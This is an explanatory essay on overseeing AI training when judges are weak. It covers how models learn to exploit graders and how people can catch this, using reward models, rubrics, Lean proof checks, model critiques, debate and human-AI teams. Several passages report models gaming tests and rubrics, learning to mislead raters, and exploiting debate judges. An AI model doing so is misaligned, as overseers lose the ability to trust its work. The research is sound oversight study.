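Flattery doesn't affect a program that checks answers, but a model can learn to exploit any case the program doesn't cover. Wen and colleagues used such a check as the reward in their programming task, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. When they rewarded real correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Models have less to exploit when a check is more complete, and very little when it is a formal proof checker.

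Learning to cheat on such checks may also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute describes work by Anthropic in which models that learned to exploit their coding tasks then misbehaved on unrelated tests.

### Noticing the problem in time

The judge used in training is the least useful one for detecting problems, because its scores keep rising despite them. The table lists the weaknesses that training exploits in each kind of judge and the checks that can reveal them.

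| Judge used in training | What training can exploit | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| People's approval | A liking for agreement, and errors that people miss in a quick check | Questions with known answers, including some where the user is wrong |
| Rubric | Lenient grading, easy points and faults that nobody listed | Graders from other companies, and new items that ask about different qualities |
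| Automatic check | Cases that the tests don't cover | A larger set of tests that training never used |

New raters are a useful check only if they judge differently from the people whose approval the model learned to win. Wen and colleagues' raters had not seen the models' answers before, but they still missed more errors after the models were trained, and the users who tried the GPT-4o update liked it. Raters with more time, better sources or an answer key would be a stronger check.

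Held-out items can also miss the damage done by training. The HealthBench checklists weren't part of the medical training, but they checked for the same sort of content as the training rubrics, so coverage rose despite the damage. The physicians' items revealed it because they checked for something else.

Testing a reward model on new pairs of ordinary answers can miss serious faults in its training data. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted raters' recorded choices and found that the reward signal could fall by half while the reward model's accuracy hardly changed. For example, if people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and a random fifth of the records are flipped, A still wins 68% of the time. The gap between the two rewards shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but accuracy depends only on which answer ranks higher, and the reward model still ranks A first.

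A different grader is most useful if it doesn't share the training grader's tendencies. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell by 8 points according to a grader from the same family as the training grader, but by 28 according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Outside graders can also disagree. When two of them compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always chose the trained model's answers, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's about 90% of the time, excluding ties. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given more weight to the extra detail than to the extra length. Only people who know what the answers are for can settle such a disagreement.

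Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They showed the rubric to the model being trained, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main training runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but not to detect whether the rubric has the wrong criteria.

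Researchers can test such detectors by planting a fault. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by giving graders known biases. Even a good check becomes less trustworthy with use. A developer who tries 50 versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on the physicians' items has also begun to select for versions that benefit from mistakes in those items.

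## What can raters do when the answer is beyond their expertise?

An answer key can show that a model has learned to please its judge, but only if the key's writers are more accurate than the model. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations with their own solutions. A leading specialist could typically solve one in about a day or less. The researchers at first thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong, but when the physicists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra's. After the corrections, Astra's total was 49 correct out of 50.

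An answer key stops working as an outcome measure when it contains about as many mistakes as the answers it is used to grade. Suppose a key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, and two models answer those 5 correctly. If the first model gets 30 of the other questions wrong, it will disagree with the key 35 times, and the key will be wrong in 5 of those cases. If the second model gets only 2 of the others wrong, it will disagree 7 times, and the key will still be wrong in 5. The second model scores 93% when it should score 98%, and it could raise its score by learning the experts' mistakes.

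Chandra and colleagues could repair their answer key because the specialists could redo each disputed calculation. They might still have missed cases where Astra and a specialist gave the same wrong answer. Such a match is unlikely because most answers were numbers that nobody could guess, though some specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

A lawyer who disagrees with a model about a contract can't settle the question by redoing a calculation. Researchers have tried several ways to give raters in this position something easier to check than the whole answer.

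### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a fixed rule can check a proof so that raters don't have to read it. Proofs written in the language Lean are detailed enough for a computer to check every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge published no paper with the proof, only 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months.

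*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. This matters because Lean itself has had a bug that let it accept one.

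A checker establishes that the code proves some statement, but people have to confirm that it is the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ when $n$ is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false and can't be proved. An assumption that nothing can satisfy is more dangerous, because it makes a theorem trivially easy to prove.

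The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect because its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The classification of finite simple groups, which also has a formal proof, is harder to confirm. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena had met nobody who had carefully checked the definitions for the most unusual groups.

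Sometimes the code and the paper differ. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a rater who saw Lean code next to a paper could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the main result.

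A rater with a proof checker therefore has to read only the statement, not the proof. That can still take an expert, and most questions about law, medicine or business have no formal statement.

### Critiques written by a model

A rater may be able to confirm a fault they couldn't find themselves. A programmer might never notice that a function fails on an empty list, but if someone points it out, they can check in seconds by running the function.

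OpenAI tested this idea with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's programs and wrote down what they had changed. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience with the programming language, then reviewed the programs. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

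CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did, even though the researchers had asked for bugs that a model critic missed at least once in three attempts. The reviewers' main weakness was making fewer comments, but they also sometimes didn't know a particular software library. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had called flawless, and most of those tasks weren't about code.

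CriticGPT also sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. Its longer critiques identified more real bugs but also included more invented ones and more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted comments and less often added any. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false reports.

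The filter worked because a contractor could run the program to see whether a reported bug was real. A rater without legal training who reads that a memo has overlooked a precedent can look up whether the precedent exists, but can't easily judge whether it matters. The critique may then only lead the rater to trust the critic instead of the answer.

### Debate

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, lets the rater see a reply to each criticism. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge should only need to settle the narrow point they disagree on.

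*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments on debate, which have given mixed results. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this setup. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, Kenton and colleagues found that debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

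Hiding a text from a judge is an imperfect way to simulate a lack of expertise. A judge can understand a passage as soon as a debater quotes it, but may not understand a step in a physics calculation no matter how often someone repeats it.

Carro and colleagues instead chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. Each person judged one debate and chose between the statements before and after reading it.

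| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate corrected some false beliefs, but the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Guessing would score 50%, so people who became unsure of a false belief and guessed would account for about half the rise. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, who would score at least 57.6% about 9% of the time by guessing. Consultancy was also a weak comparison, because the adviser argued for the false statement as often as the true one. Anyone who always believed the adviser would score 50%, but real models are right more often than that.

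Weighted votes by groups of people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The results for model judges were mixed. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the fall.

Developers would like to use a judge's verdicts as a training reward, which gives debaters a reason to exploit the judge. In one 2026 study that Carro and colleagues describe, training debaters against a weaker model judge improved its accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit it. In another, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training with a model's feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports a benefit, but it cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which every method's success rate fell as the model grew stronger, though debate had the highest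 rate of the four for a given gap in ability between the judge and the model.

### When a second model is surprised

Debate takes several rounds of argument for each answer. A much cheaper warning sign is whether a second model finds the answer surprising. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. A language model gives a probability to each token, meaning each word or part of a word, based on what came before. If the second model gives probability $p_t$ to token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, its surprise is

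$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big)$$

For a two-token answer, the second model's surprise is 1.2 if it gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and 10 if it gives them 0.5 and 0.02. In one case, a Llama model confidently answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A Qwen model gave "1942" a low probability, which flagged the mistake.

We can score such a signal by how often it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher value than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. On multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. A model's own uncertainty can't reveal mistakes it makes with full confidence, but a model with different training may not make the same ones.

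Gorbett and Jana used only small models, with at most eight billion parameters. On school mathematics, their signal scored only 0.62. Comparing the first model's answer with the second model's own solution scored 0.90, but that takes more computing.

The signal fails when both models make the same mistake. For one pair of about equal accuracy, it scored 0.42 on trivia questions, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The second model was at least as accurate as the first in every pair, so the signal might only reflect the stronger model's greater knowledge. The results don't show whether a weaker model's surprise would be a useful warning about a stronger one.

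### Does a person with a model beat the better of the two?

A person could provide the second opinion instead. The combination can beat both the person and the model only if they make different mistakes and someone can tell which to believe. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. People find it hard to add anything when the model is already better than they are. A gain is more likely when they are more accurate than the model, or when the AI does only part of the task.

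Jain and colleagues looked for a gain under these harder conditions. Their raters and a model that could search the web both checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence, took its most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, they replaced the model's verdict with the raters' majority vote.

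| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Model | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Model, with raters deciding doubtful sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with raters seeing the model's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

So a less accurate judge improved a more accurate one by deciding only the cases that were hard for the model. The 89.3% figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing which cut-offs worked best on these sentences.

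Raters' accuracy depended heavily on what they saw. Showing them the model's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation may simply defer to it. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages helped raters when the model was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong.

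Practice probably explains part of the last row, though, because many of those raters may have done the task before. When the researchers tested separate groups at the same time, the evidence raised a single rater's accuracy on the doubtful sentences only from 69.3% to 73.3%. In a later round, practised raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

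A larger study was less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. They chose tasks that both people and models often got wrong, to leave room for improvement. A majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

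The researchers tried two kinds of help. Sonnet gave raters up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it could with high confidence and left the rest to the rater. The table shows how often the raters' vote was right. The middle column is calculated from the researchers' other figures.

| | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
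|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

With help, people agreed with the models more, even when the models were wrong. A developer who looked only at the first column would conclude that Gemini's help worked, but raters had become much worse at correcting its mistakes. Showing people alternative answers didn't prevent this. On questions about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time.

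Some of the damage may come from the particular assistants, which couldn't search the web. The suggested answers lowered raters' accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26 points. Shi and colleagues also caution that other differences between the groups of raters could have affected the comparison. They didn't test showing people evidence without a verdict, which had worked best for Jain and colleagues.

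Choosing afterwards between the person's answer and the model's didn't help either. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and raters. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. Jain and colleagues had a confidence measure that worked well on one task, whereas Shi and colleagues applied the same rules across very different tasks.

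People may still be more useful than a second model. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. Choosing perfectly between a person and either model would also have given better results than choosing perfectly between the two models.

### When to let a person overrule the model

A rater who overrules a model grader is like the expert in Meehl's broken-leg problem who overrules a formula. In Shi and colleagues' study, on the questions where only the people or only Sonnet was right, the people were right 45% of the time and Sonnet 55%. Always siding with the people would therefore have lowered accuracy by nearly three points compared with using Sonnet alone, while siding with them only when they were right would have raised it by almost 13.

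Grove and Meehl suspected that good overrides might be hidden among bad ones, and here there were many of both. But raters' confidence didn't separate them well enough to be useful, so people who feel sure enough to overrule a model can't reliably judge when to do it.

Jain and colleagues avoided relying on that feeling by using the model's confidence to choose which sentences people would decide. A developer can use a similar rule wherever past results show that people beat the model on a recognisable kind of case. But people never see the model's confident mistakes. Based on the published accuracies, the model got about 236 sentences wrong and was confident about roughly 125 of them, so more than half of its mistakes never reached a rater.

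People can still overrule those mistakes when, as in the hip-cast case, they can point to a fact that anyone can check. Critiques and evidence are most useful here because they help people find such facts. A rater with only a vague doubt could send the answer for a slower review without changing the verdict. Recording the rater's own judgement before showing the model's may also help, though Shi and colleagues, who suggest this, didn't try it.

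### Tests in which only the researchers know the answer

Researchers can test all these methods by giving raters questions that are too hard for them but not for everyone. Because the researchers know the correct answers, they can count the raters' mistakes with and without help. Carro and colleagues did this by choosing unfamiliar topics, and Michael and colleagues did it by hiding a text from the raters. Wen and colleagues' three-minute limit on reading had a similar effect.

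Planting errors works where no answer key exists, but the choice of errors affects the result. McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on mistakes that ChatGPT had made and a rater had already caught. These were more natural than the planted bugs, but choosing mistakes that a rater had caught made them easier for people to spot. Neither set represents the model mistakes that nobody notices, which matter most here.

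Training can also make a test result out of date. Carro and colleagues' debaters were not trained against the people who judged them, so a developer who used those people's verdicts as a reward would need to repeat the test as training went on.

The hardest step is moving from questions that some expert can answer to questions that nobody can. Researchers can test novices, students and specialists on the same material to see how quickly a method gets worse as the gap between what the rater knows and what the material requires widens. Extending that trend to models that know more than any specialist is a guess, and the TheoPhysEval specialists' mistakes show that even the answers treated as correct can be wrong.

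Researchers could use mathematics to test raters on mistakes that nobody knows about yet. More than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came without Lean code, and OpenAI has since retracted three of those because of a sign error. Researchers could ask mathematicians to judge such papers, some with a model's critique and some after a debate, and keep the verdicts sealed while a model tries to write each proof in Lean. Proofs that passed Lean's check would confirm some verdicts, and proofs with errors that couldn't be fixed would show which mathematicians had noticed a real mistake.
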